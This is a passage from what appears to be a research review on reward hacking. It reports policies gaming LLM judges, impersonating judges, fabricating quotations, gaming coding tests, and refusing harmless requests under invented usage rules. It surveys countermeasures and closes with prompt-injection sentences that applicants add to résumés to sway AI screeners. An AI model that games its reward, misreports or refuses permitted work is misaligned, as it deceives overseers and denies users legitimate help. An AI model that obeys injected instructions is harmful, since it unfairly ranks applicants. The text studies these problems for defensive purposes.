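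The score of 12 to 6 makes the false-positive rate look worse than it is. Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure predicts which flaws a policy exploits at all. Exposure ranked an exploited flaw above an unexploited one 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate alone did so 94% of the time. The 12 runs also began from only three starting policies. Lyu and colleagues ran a stricter test with six more runs, each with its own starting policy. They chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions, and exposure was right in all six runs.

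Exposure also predicts how soon exploitation of a flaw increases. Exploitation rose sharply after the policy had been rewarded for it a few hundred times, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of training steps before the rise.

But it doesn't predict how a run ends. Once one trick fills most of the answers, the average score in each group approaches that trick's acceptance rate, and only a trick that the judge accepts more often can still spread. In six runs, a second trick became common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. A trick's false-positive rate may therefore matter more later in training, if the policy still produces that trick occasionally.

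Unlike Hardt and colleagues' Contestant, who always finds the best response, a policy starts with the highest-reward behavior it happens to find, so a serious flaw in the judge can stay harmless as long as the policy never tries to exploit it.

### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In 7 pairs the policy exploited a flaw only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it exploit one only on the easy problems.

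The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Early in training, the judges with exploitable flaws accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 65% of answers to easy ones, but they were equally lenient toward tricks on both. GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem. Because most answers to hard problems were rejected, a successful trick on a hard problem received an advantage about 2.6 times as large as one on an easy problem.

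The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which could account for some of the difference. If the explanation is right, it is awkward for developers, because a policy also has the most to learn from hard problems.

### Blocking one flaw

An operator who discovers a trick can add a rule against it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with one type of trick always rejected. (Revising the judge itself as the policy learns is a separate experiment.)

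In two runs, the researchers blocked the flaw with the highest false-positive rate. This made no important difference, because the policy had been exploiting a different flaw and did so again. In the other two runs, they blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another flaw instead, after a delay of 10 steps out of 300 in one run and 20 in the other.

Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. The highest remaining exposure correctly predicted the new leading trick in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the fourth run, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all of the starting policy's answers, so the trick brought almost no advantage.

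Patching one trick at a time helped very little. However, there were only four runs, and blocking every flaw with substantial exposure might work much better.

### When the more accurate judge is easier to exploit

One of the judges was a version of another with extra training in checking math answers. The extra training raised accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93% to 98%. But on hard problems, the policy exploited the improved judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

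The improved judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers but far more lenient toward certain empty ones. It accepted one type of empty answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and another on 61%, compared with 37%. The accuracy test couldn't detect this because the policy's ordinary answers almost never take these forms.

Newer judges may have fewer of these particular weaknesses. One recent model accepted only two of the 14 types. Lyu and colleagues calculated an exposure below 0.2 for those two, so they did not train against that model.

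The experiments are good evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first when it already produces several types of trick, but weak evidence about how often it would come to produce them naturally. The starting policy produced the 14 types of trick in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in the data for a short preliminary round of training. In the main runs, the planted tricks made up about a quarter of that data. Without them, the policy exploited no flaws within 300 steps.

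### Ordinary mistakes that a judge accepts

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems against various judges, for 12 policy-judge pairs in all. The study planted no exploits, and the judges received each problem and proposed solution but no reference answer. The table shows seven of the pairs over 150 training steps. The accuracy columns use problems held out from training, and the last column gives the judge's false-positive rate on the policy's training answers.

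| Policy | Judge | Share of answers accepted | Share of answers correct | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 56% → 98% |
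| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 36% → 78% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 22% → 54% |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in every pair where Wang recorded it. True accuracy stayed flat or fell, and no pair's average ever gained more than 4 percentage points. Unlike Gao and colleagues' curves, these results show no rise before the fall.

The tricks also differed from Lyu and colleagues' empty answers, because the policies learned to write fluent, confident solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic slip. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, every step is right except the final addition, which is off by ten.

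To check whether the policies were too small to learn anything in 150 steps, Wang trained both again with true correctness as the reward. The larger policy gained about 5 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller one gained about 2 points, which is within the margin of error, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence about the judge. The steep falls in accuracy are stronger evidence, because the small policy was still at 32% at step 150 with true correctness as the reward, compared with 2% under the weakest judge.

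A developer watching the training run might have missed all this, because accuracy on the sampled training answers rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs. In the four pairs Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy's random samples becoming more concentrated on the answers it already favored. When he took only the policy's most likely answer to each problem, he detected no improvement.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

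Policies fooled the stronger judges less. Wang measures this by dividing the rise in a judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, by the largest rise possible. For the small policy and the 7B judge, the rate rose from 16% to 47%, which is 37% of the possible rise. For the 1.5B judge, the policy achieved about 98% of the possible rise.

A good judge might be hard to fool however capable the policy is, or only because it is more capable than the policy. In the first case, a good judge will stay good as policies improve, but in the second, every judge will eventually fail.

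Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, take the second view and describe reward hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. Their paper is mainly about adding a critic, but its baseline is a policy trained against a frozen judge alone. The policy is a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more capable than the policies in the other experiments, and the judge is the smaller Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the competition-style math problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that, soon passed it, and peaked at about 73%, then declined while its reward kept rising.

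By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. This looks like the manipulation that Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked it faster. But weakening the judge lowered both its absolute ability and its ability relative to the policy, so either could explain the result.

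Wang looked for judge-policy pairs for which the two explanations predict different results. A 3B judge has about six times as many parameters as a 0.5B policy, while a 7B judge has about five times as many as a 1.5B policy. The 0.5B policy fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy fooled the 7B judge, and about twice as deeply. If a judge's size relative to its policy were what protected it, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. A second pair of comparisons also counted against that explanation.

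Across all 12 pairs, the depth of the hacking correlated at −0.69 with how well the judge initially told right answers from wrong ones, and at −0.30 with the judge's lead over the policy. With so few pairs, the difference between those correlations could be due to chance. A judge's ability also depends on more than its size, since at 7 to 8 billion parameters the depth ranged from 37% to 85% depending on which company's model served as the judge.

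Other experiments that vary the size of the policy or the judge give some support to each explanation. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical, so the stronger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write fiction. According to a 32B gold judge, a 4B policy wrote better when trained against an 8B or 14B judge than against a 4B one. This shows that judge size matters but is consistent with both explanations. When they trained policies of different sizes against a single 4B judge that reasons before it decides, the 8B policy's quality peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy's around step 320, while the smallest policies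 were still near their best at the end. This favors the second explanation, since only the policy's strength changed.

Wang's comparisons suggest that the judge's own ability is the more likely explanation when the judge is at least as strong as the policy. He tested only one judge smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so it wasn't really weaker. None of these experiments separates the two explanations when the policy is much stronger than the judge, as it will be if developers use last year's model to judge this year's.

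### Judges that answer first

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that whether the judge has a reference answer matters more than either kind of strength. Without one, even a stronger judge can only assess how plausible a proposed answer looks.

In the main experiment, a 4B model wrote answers to grade-school math problems, judged them itself, and trained on its own verdicts. It had to answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When the reward was exact-match correctness instead, the inflation disappeared.

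The wrong answers also fooled judges not used in the training. A 14B judge accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before the training and 77% afterward. A panel of three judges from different companies, which all had to agree, accepted 44% before and 55% afterward.

Asking the judge to recompute the solution before giving a verdict didn't help much. It still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. But when Zhou made the same model commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%.

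The guarantee therefore depends on the judge's ability. It is strong on grade-school math, where the judge rarely errs, and much weaker for a judge like the one Kenton and colleagues used, which got a third of its problems wrong.

Zhou's analysis also helps with the dispute over the policy's strength. The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share correct can't be larger than the share that are wrong. At an accuracy of 21%, the limit is 79 points, and Zhou observed a gap of 74. When he let the model show its reasoning, its accuracy was 84%, the limit was 16 points, and the observed gap was 9. A more capable policy may be better at fooling a judge, but it also gives fewer wrong answers on a given set of problems. Using harder problems increases the number of wrong answers again.

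### Judges that reason

Zhou's remedy works only for questions with a definite answer, which essay prompts don't have. For tasks like essay writing, many developers have turned to reasoning models as judges, which write out a long chain of thought before giving a verdict. They do better on standard tests of judging.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning judges work as the reward in training. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores on general instructions. For policies trained against judges that don't reason, the training judge's scores approached the maximum of 9 while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curve. Larger judges, up to 14B parameters, delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

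Policies trained against the reasoning judges also scored higher and higher with the gold judge, rising sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues inspected roughly 100 answers from one policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests. Every answer claimed that a usage rule prohibited the task, invented a rule to match, falsely signaled that the answer was over, and added a favorable assessment of its own refusal.

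The gold judge rated such answers highly, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to catch them. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which came from the same company but had no part in the training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy, a small model, won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons against a baseline model, placing it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

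The result undermines the method that all these experiments share, because a gold judge is useful only as long as the policy can't fool it too. Without human readers, Liu and colleagues would have reported that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking.

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking in fiction writing. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories, but in seven of eight comparisons the gold judge preferred the policy trained with a judge that answered immediately. Extra training could even make a reasoning judge a worse source of reward. A version that was 79% accurate produced a better policy than a later version that was 82% accurate.

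The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues' successful judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When the researchers skipped that stage and trained the 4B judge only by reinforcement learning, it agreed with the gold judge almost as well as before, but the policy's gold scores collapsed in the usual way. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and their gold judge wrote no reasoning to imitate.

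In both studies, the judges that did best were those most like the gold judge. They may have inherited its errors, so a policy that learned to score well with one would also score well with the other. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result. When they had a different, larger model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained against an immediate-answer judge in 42 pairs, which is close to chance. In one of the settings where those judges did better, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.

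## Experiments: improving the judge while the model trains against it

The judges in those experiments never changed, but a developer can also revise the judge during training. A policy that can no longer use one exploit may find another, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' blocked-flaw runs, so a judge that catches every old exploit may be no harder to fool than before.

Defenses that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them. A convincing test of a revised judge therefore involves training a new policy against it for long enough to find new exploits, and measuring true quality without relying on the judge. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies this test outside language models. Earlier work had found that a reward function learned alongside one policy could fail to train another from scratch. The repaired reward functions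 mostly passed, but in a glucose-monitoring task results got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

### Retraining on the latest policy's outputs

As a policy trains, its answers look less and less like the ones its reward model learned from. To address this, iterated RLHF repeats RLHF in rounds, each time collecting fresh preferences on the current policy's answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says this kind of updating reduces the mismatch.

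In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and provided preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round.

In the most successful version, the reward model learned from the preferences of all rounds so far, and each round trained a new policy from the original model. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, while in the fourth it stayed positive. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained in the fourth.

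Restarting the policy mattered a lot. When each round instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model was still getting new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the long training, which had left the policy's answers with too little variety. So improving the judge may not help a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier version.

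The setup favors retraining because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. In practice, both human raters and LLM judges can be fooled. Liu and colleagues' refusing policy, for example, fooled GPT-4.1.

*Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model continually within a single training run. With a fixed reward model, the policy's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its reward jumped to nearly the maximum. When the reward model and policy were trained together, accuracy ended at 58.05%. This comparison covers only the policy trained alongside the reward model, so it doesn't show how the final reward model would do against a new policy.

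A test on a much larger model was less encouraging. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to write a counselor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. During training, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and the policy began asking several questions at once.

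They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which a reply without such habits beat a reply with at least one, and added them to the original set of about 30,000. They then retrained the reward model, and its accuracy on ordinary test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new policy against it, the policy's reward kept rising, while its score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, rose and then fell as before. Most of the habits the new policy exploited were new.

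Differences in the labels may partly explain why retraining helped in one study and not the other. Wolf and colleagues' gold model graded whatever the latest policy wrote, including outputs with flaws nobody had noticed. Baldo and colleagues corrected only the flaws on their list, and they required the preferred replies to score well with the old reward model, so its other errors could carry over. They also retrained only once.

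Their own remedy is to keep revising a list of penalties during the run. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for suspicious habits among the high-scoring ones, and can add one penalty to the list. A second model checks every answer against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers trigger it.

With this list, the counseling policy ended at 3.80 on MindEval, compared with 3.37 for the policy trained with the original reward model alone. Its score had fallen from a peak of 3.92 but was still above the other policy's peak of 3.69. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmark, which could have favored the method, but a grader from another company gave the same ranking. Baldo and colleagues tested the list while it was still changing, so the result is stronger evidence for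 constantly revising the judge than for any finished version of it.

### Searching for exploits in advance

Retraining on a policy's outputs can correct only the flaws that the policy has already found. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a second model to find them first. This attacker writes answers that the target reward model likes and another reward model dislikes. Its reward is

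$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the other model's score, and $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. An answer below that threshold earns less than any answer above it.

With $\lambda = 10$, which is in the range tested, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the other model gives the attacker a reward of 21. An answer that scores 2 with both gives it −18, whether the answer is good or both models overrate it. Training therefore doesn't push the attacker toward errors that the two models share.

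Human judges confirmed that the reward model had preferred a worse answer in 100% of sampled attacks on a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% on a 70-billion one and 79% on a 340-billion one. The 27-billion model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these attacks to a reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrain the model from scratch. They then train a new attacker against the retrained model. After two rounds, the attacks stop working.

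That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since each new attacker searched in the same way. But the researchers also trained ordinary policies against the revised reward models, and these policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional reward model. This is the better test because an ordinary policy can exploit any error, including one that two reward models share. In a version of the experiment with a gold model, the policy's best score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score stayed high for longer.

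The method needs about three times as much computation as standard RLHF. Using many more than 1,000 attacks made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks are so alike. The score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer who looked only at that test would have seen little benefit.

### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. The developer can take the average or, more cautiously, use the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such combinations with a gold model and found that they reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, confirmed the benefit but found that some kinds of reward hacking remained because all the reward models made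 the same mistakes.

A standard formula explains why shared mistakes matter so much. If each of $n$ reward models has an error with variance 1, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

Ten reward models reduce the variance to 0.1 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.55 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can bring the variance below 0.5.

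Training against a group of reward models makes their shared errors a bigger problem, because the policy favors whichever errors still raise its reward. With five reward models, a trick that exploits an error in one of them raises the average score by only a fifth as much as it raises that model's score, and it may not raise the lowest score at all. A trick that works equally well on all five raises both the average and the lowest score by the full amount.

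The errors therefore need to differ, which is hard to arrange. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs (the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text) than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in later training. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different models doesn't guarantee different errors in the answers that optimization reaches. For example, Zhou's panel of judges from three companies accepted more wrong answers after the policy had trained against a separate judge.

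Wolf and colleagues tried combining the reward models from successive rounds. When each model had 70 million parameters, the combination did no better than the latest reward model alone. When each had 160 million, using either the average or the lowest of their scores gave results close to those from pooling all the data.

Studies of this method train new policies against the combined judge instead of relying on old exploits. But the individual judges usually stay fixed throughout training, so the policy has the whole run to find an error they share.

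### Training the judge and policy in a game

In the fourth method, an opponent trains alongside the judge or the policy. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a policy solve grade-school math problems in two roles. In both roles, the policy earned reward for convincing the judge, but its solution had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

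After each round, the researchers retrained the judge from its starting point on a mix of solutions from all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong. They used the problems' known answers to tell which were correct. They then started the policy's training over against the new judge.

They tested the judges against newly trained policies that had only the sneaky role, with three different rewards. A judge built with a hundredth of the policy's computing power could be exploited at first, but after one revision no attacker found an exploit within 8,000 steps. Against a judge with a thousandth of the policy's computing power, attackers generally took longer in later rounds, but two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round.

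Some of that progress reflects tuning. Kirchner and colleagues chose how much data to keep from each round by checking whether the smaller of those two judges became more robust, then used the same mix for other model sizes. The method also failed at both extremes of judge size. Training was unstable when the judge was a ten-thousandth of the policy's size, measured by compute, and a judge as large as the policy didn't become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a policy so similar to its judge can predict the judge's mistakes.

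In a simpler version, the policy had no roles and earned reward only for convincing the judge, as in ordinary RLHF. Later judges generally took longer to fool under this setup, but they weren't always better at resisting attackers trained with the other two rewards. So a judge can learn to resist one kind of attacker without becoming more robust in general.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) builds on this work by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. The experiments used a judge with 1.5 billion parameters and a solver with 7 billion, so they don't show whether the method works with larger models.

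Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model alone and add a detector, the Auditor. A policy called the Hacker tries to earn high reward without being caught, while the Auditor learns to recognize its exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy, whose reward is

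$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the usual reward, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how harsh the penalty is. In one test, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer at the first value keeps 79% of its reward, and one at the second keeps 4%.

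They also ran several of the other methods on the same tasks. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Gives in when a user disputes a correct answer | Games the tests in coding tasks | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.1% | 3.8% | 142 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 56.9% | 341 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% | 219 |
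| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 36.4% | 198 |
| Reward model retrained once on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 32.3% | 184 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 157 |

Every revision reduced gaming, but it stayed above the starting model's level. The gap was largest in coding, where even the policy trained with the Auditor gamed the tests almost five times as often as the starting model.

The Auditor's lead over the retrained reward model may come from its access to the reward model's internal activity, or from its many rounds against the Hacker. Either is more likely than the explanation Beigi and colleagues give, which is that retraining is a one-time fix while the Auditor acts throughout training. The Auditor is frozen during that training, so it is a one-time fix too. Beigi and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, as the inventors of the winning method do in most such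 comparisons.

### Debate

To train their judge, Kirchner and colleagues had to know which solutions were correct. In debate, the judge gets help from a critic instead. Kenton and colleagues used a single policy as both solver and critic. It solved a math problem and then argued that the solution was wrong. A frozen judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times. Each role's reward was its share of the votes, so if six went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

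With the critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training against the judge alone and 77.3% for training on the true answers. The difference at the peak is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of declining, which matters more in practice. Developers usually use an LLM judge because they don't have the true answers, so they can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

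The critic also has to keep learning, because in preliminary experiments adding a frozen critic gave no better results than using the judge alone. This makes the main result hard to classify. The policy could adapt throughout, so the test didn't depend on old exploits. But the critic was adapting too, so the experiment didn't test a new policy against a finished evaluator.

The critic can also game the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy.

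Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, who trained a 30-billion-parameter model in a similar debate. The solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy, since the model could solve most of them before training.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debate without any training and found that it helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. A critic that learns to bluff could undermine both conditions.

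### Forgetting old exploits

When both sides keep changing, a judge can lose its resistance to an exploit that the policy has stopped using. If recent training data contain no padded answers, the judge can drift back toward rewarding length. Researchers can test for this directly by saving old exploits and trying them on later versions of the judge. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting this way for safety training, as the average rise in the success rate of attacks that had worked earlier.

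The evidence about forgetting in judges is mostly indirect. Wolf and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on the latest round's data with one trained on an equally large sample from all rounds. The model trained on the mixed sample did only slightly better. A model trained on all the data did better still, but by the fourth round it had four times as many comparisons. Most of the benefit of keeping old data therefore seems to come from having more data, with forgetting playing a small part at most.

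Beigi and colleagues' results are more consistent with forgetting. Their Auditor trains partly on a store of past exploits that it still fails to catch. The final policy gamed the coding tests 25.0% of the time with a store of 250 exploits, 18.4% with 1,000 and 18.1% with 2,000. A small store would cause forgetting, but it also gives the Auditor less varied examples at any one time, so either could explain the difference.

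### Going in circles

The two sides can also keep beating each other's latest version without either getting better overall. If a judge overrates long answers, the policy pads its answers until the judge learns to mark down length. The policy then switches to very short answers, the judge learns to mark those down, and padding works again. The lenders and borrowers in Couto and colleagues' model can cycle similarly. Cycling is more likely when the judge forgets old exploits, because an exploit can return only if the judge no longer catches it.

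A policy's reward is a poor guide to progress when both sides are training, because it can stay level whether they are improving, going in circles, or learning nothing. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested solvers against critics from different points in training. The solver improved against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved against a given solver until about 25%. After those points, neither made consistent progress, and there was no clear cycling.

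But they matched each version only with opponents from within 5% of the run before or after it. This test could miss a slower cycle, in which the solver returns to a trick it dropped much earlier. Matching the final solver against critics from the whole run would be more informative.

Other signs of circling are weak. In one of Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the sneaky policy needed fewer steps to fool the judge in the third round than in the first, though later judges took longer to fool. The reward in that experiment put giving the kind of answer the role required (right when helpful, wrong when sneaky) ahead of persuading the judge. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the judge learned to recognize the styles instead of the errors. That would explain the lack of progress even if there was no cycle.

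Beigi and colleagues guard against circling by training the Hacker against a slowly changing average of past Auditors. When they made the average change twice as fast, the final policy gamed the coding tests 21.5% of the time instead of 18.4%, which is consistent with circling. In *GPT-Red* (2026), a large study of automated attacks on language models, attackers kept moving to new strategies as defenders blocked the old ones. But the defenders also improved against attacks held out from training, which looks more like progress than a cycle.

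## Experiments: applicants who try to sway an AI résumé screener

Wolf and colleagues could restart their policy from its original version after each round, but employers can't make job applicants forget the tricks they've learned. Most experiments on résumé screening therefore don't use live applicants. Instead, researchers alter some résumés in a set and check how the screener's choices change.

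### One applicant who adds a sentence

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two language models rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They then added a sentence to one résumé without adding any qualifications. The sentence was either praise, calling the candidate exceptionally well qualified, or an instruction to rate the candidate above everyone else whatever the résumé said.

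In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. The other pool had five stronger candidates with ten years and five weaker ones with five. The table gives the average number of places the résumé gained and, in brackets, the share of trials in which it moved up.

| Who adds the sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
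|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| A stronger candidate in a mixed pool | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed pool | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Among ten equal candidates, a résumé's average starting rank is 5.5, so a sentence that always moved its résumé to first place would raise it by 4.5 places on average. It would raise the résumé in 90% of trials, since a résumé already in first place can't rise. DeepSeek-V3.2's results came close to both limits. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but often followed the instruction.

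Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality limit the manipulation's effect and that weaker candidates occasionally overtake stronger ones. This understates the results for DeepSeek-V3.2. The bottom five places average 8, so weaker candidates who gained 6.5 places finished at 1.5 or better on average, ahead of nearly all the stronger ones. Praise worked less often, but the weaker résumés that did rise gained at least seven places on average.

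The weaker candidates still met the job's minimum requirement, so the experiment shows that one sentence can outweigh five years of experience, but not that it can get an unqualified person accepted.

### When most of the pool does it

The gain shrank as more candidates added the sentence, and was close to zero once about eight of the ten had done so. A contest for a fixed number of places predicts a decline like this. Suppose the screener always ranks résumés with the sentence above those without it. If $k$ of ten equal candidates add it, they share the top $k$ places, and their average gain is

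$$\frac{10-k}{2}$$

One injector gains 4.5 places, five gain 2.5 each, and ten gain nothing.

In this simple model, the incentive to inject doesn't shrink as more candidates do it. If nine candidates add the sentence, the tenth finishes last. Adding it too would move the tenth up to an average place of 5.5, the same 4.5-place gain that a lone injector gets.

Real screeners may be less exploitable than the simple model implies. With eight injectors, about two thirds of them would move up by at least one place in that model, but Baxi and colleagues report success rates near zero. The screeners may have given less weight to a sentence that appeared in almost every résumé.

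The ranking can still be damaged when the average gain is zero. If all ten candidates add the sentence, the average gain is always zero, however badly the screener shuffles them, because each place one candidate gains is lost by another. A pool of equal candidates also has no correct order to disturb. But if the candidates differ and everyone except the best one adds the sentence, then in the simple model the best candidate drops from first to last, while the other nine gain only one place each.

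Baxi and colleagues didn't test that case. In their mixed pools, either only the stronger candidates or only the weaker ones used injection, and the gains shrank there too as more of them used it.

For now, the results for a single injector are probably more relevant. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés. If injectors are spread evenly at that rate, a pool of ten applicants that includes any injectors will almost always include only one.

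### What a synthetic pool leaves out

These results come from one job advertisement, one ranking prompt and résumés built on one template, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. For example, if an employer scores each résumé separately against a fixed cut-off, with no limit on places, injectors wouldn't compete with each other and the gain might not shrink at all.

The order in which an AI screener sees résumés can affect its judgment even when no applicant tries to sway it. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four newer models on 210 résumés with known differences in qualifications. When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time if it came first. Baxi and colleagues shuffled the order in every round, so this shouldn't bias their averages, but an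 employer who runs a ranking only once could get a result skewed by the order of the résumés.

Synthetic applicants also have nothing to lose by cheating, and they don't revise a sentence that fails. The experiments therefore measure how much a given trick sways a given screener, but they can't show how many people would use it or what they would try next.

### Résumés in a language model's own style

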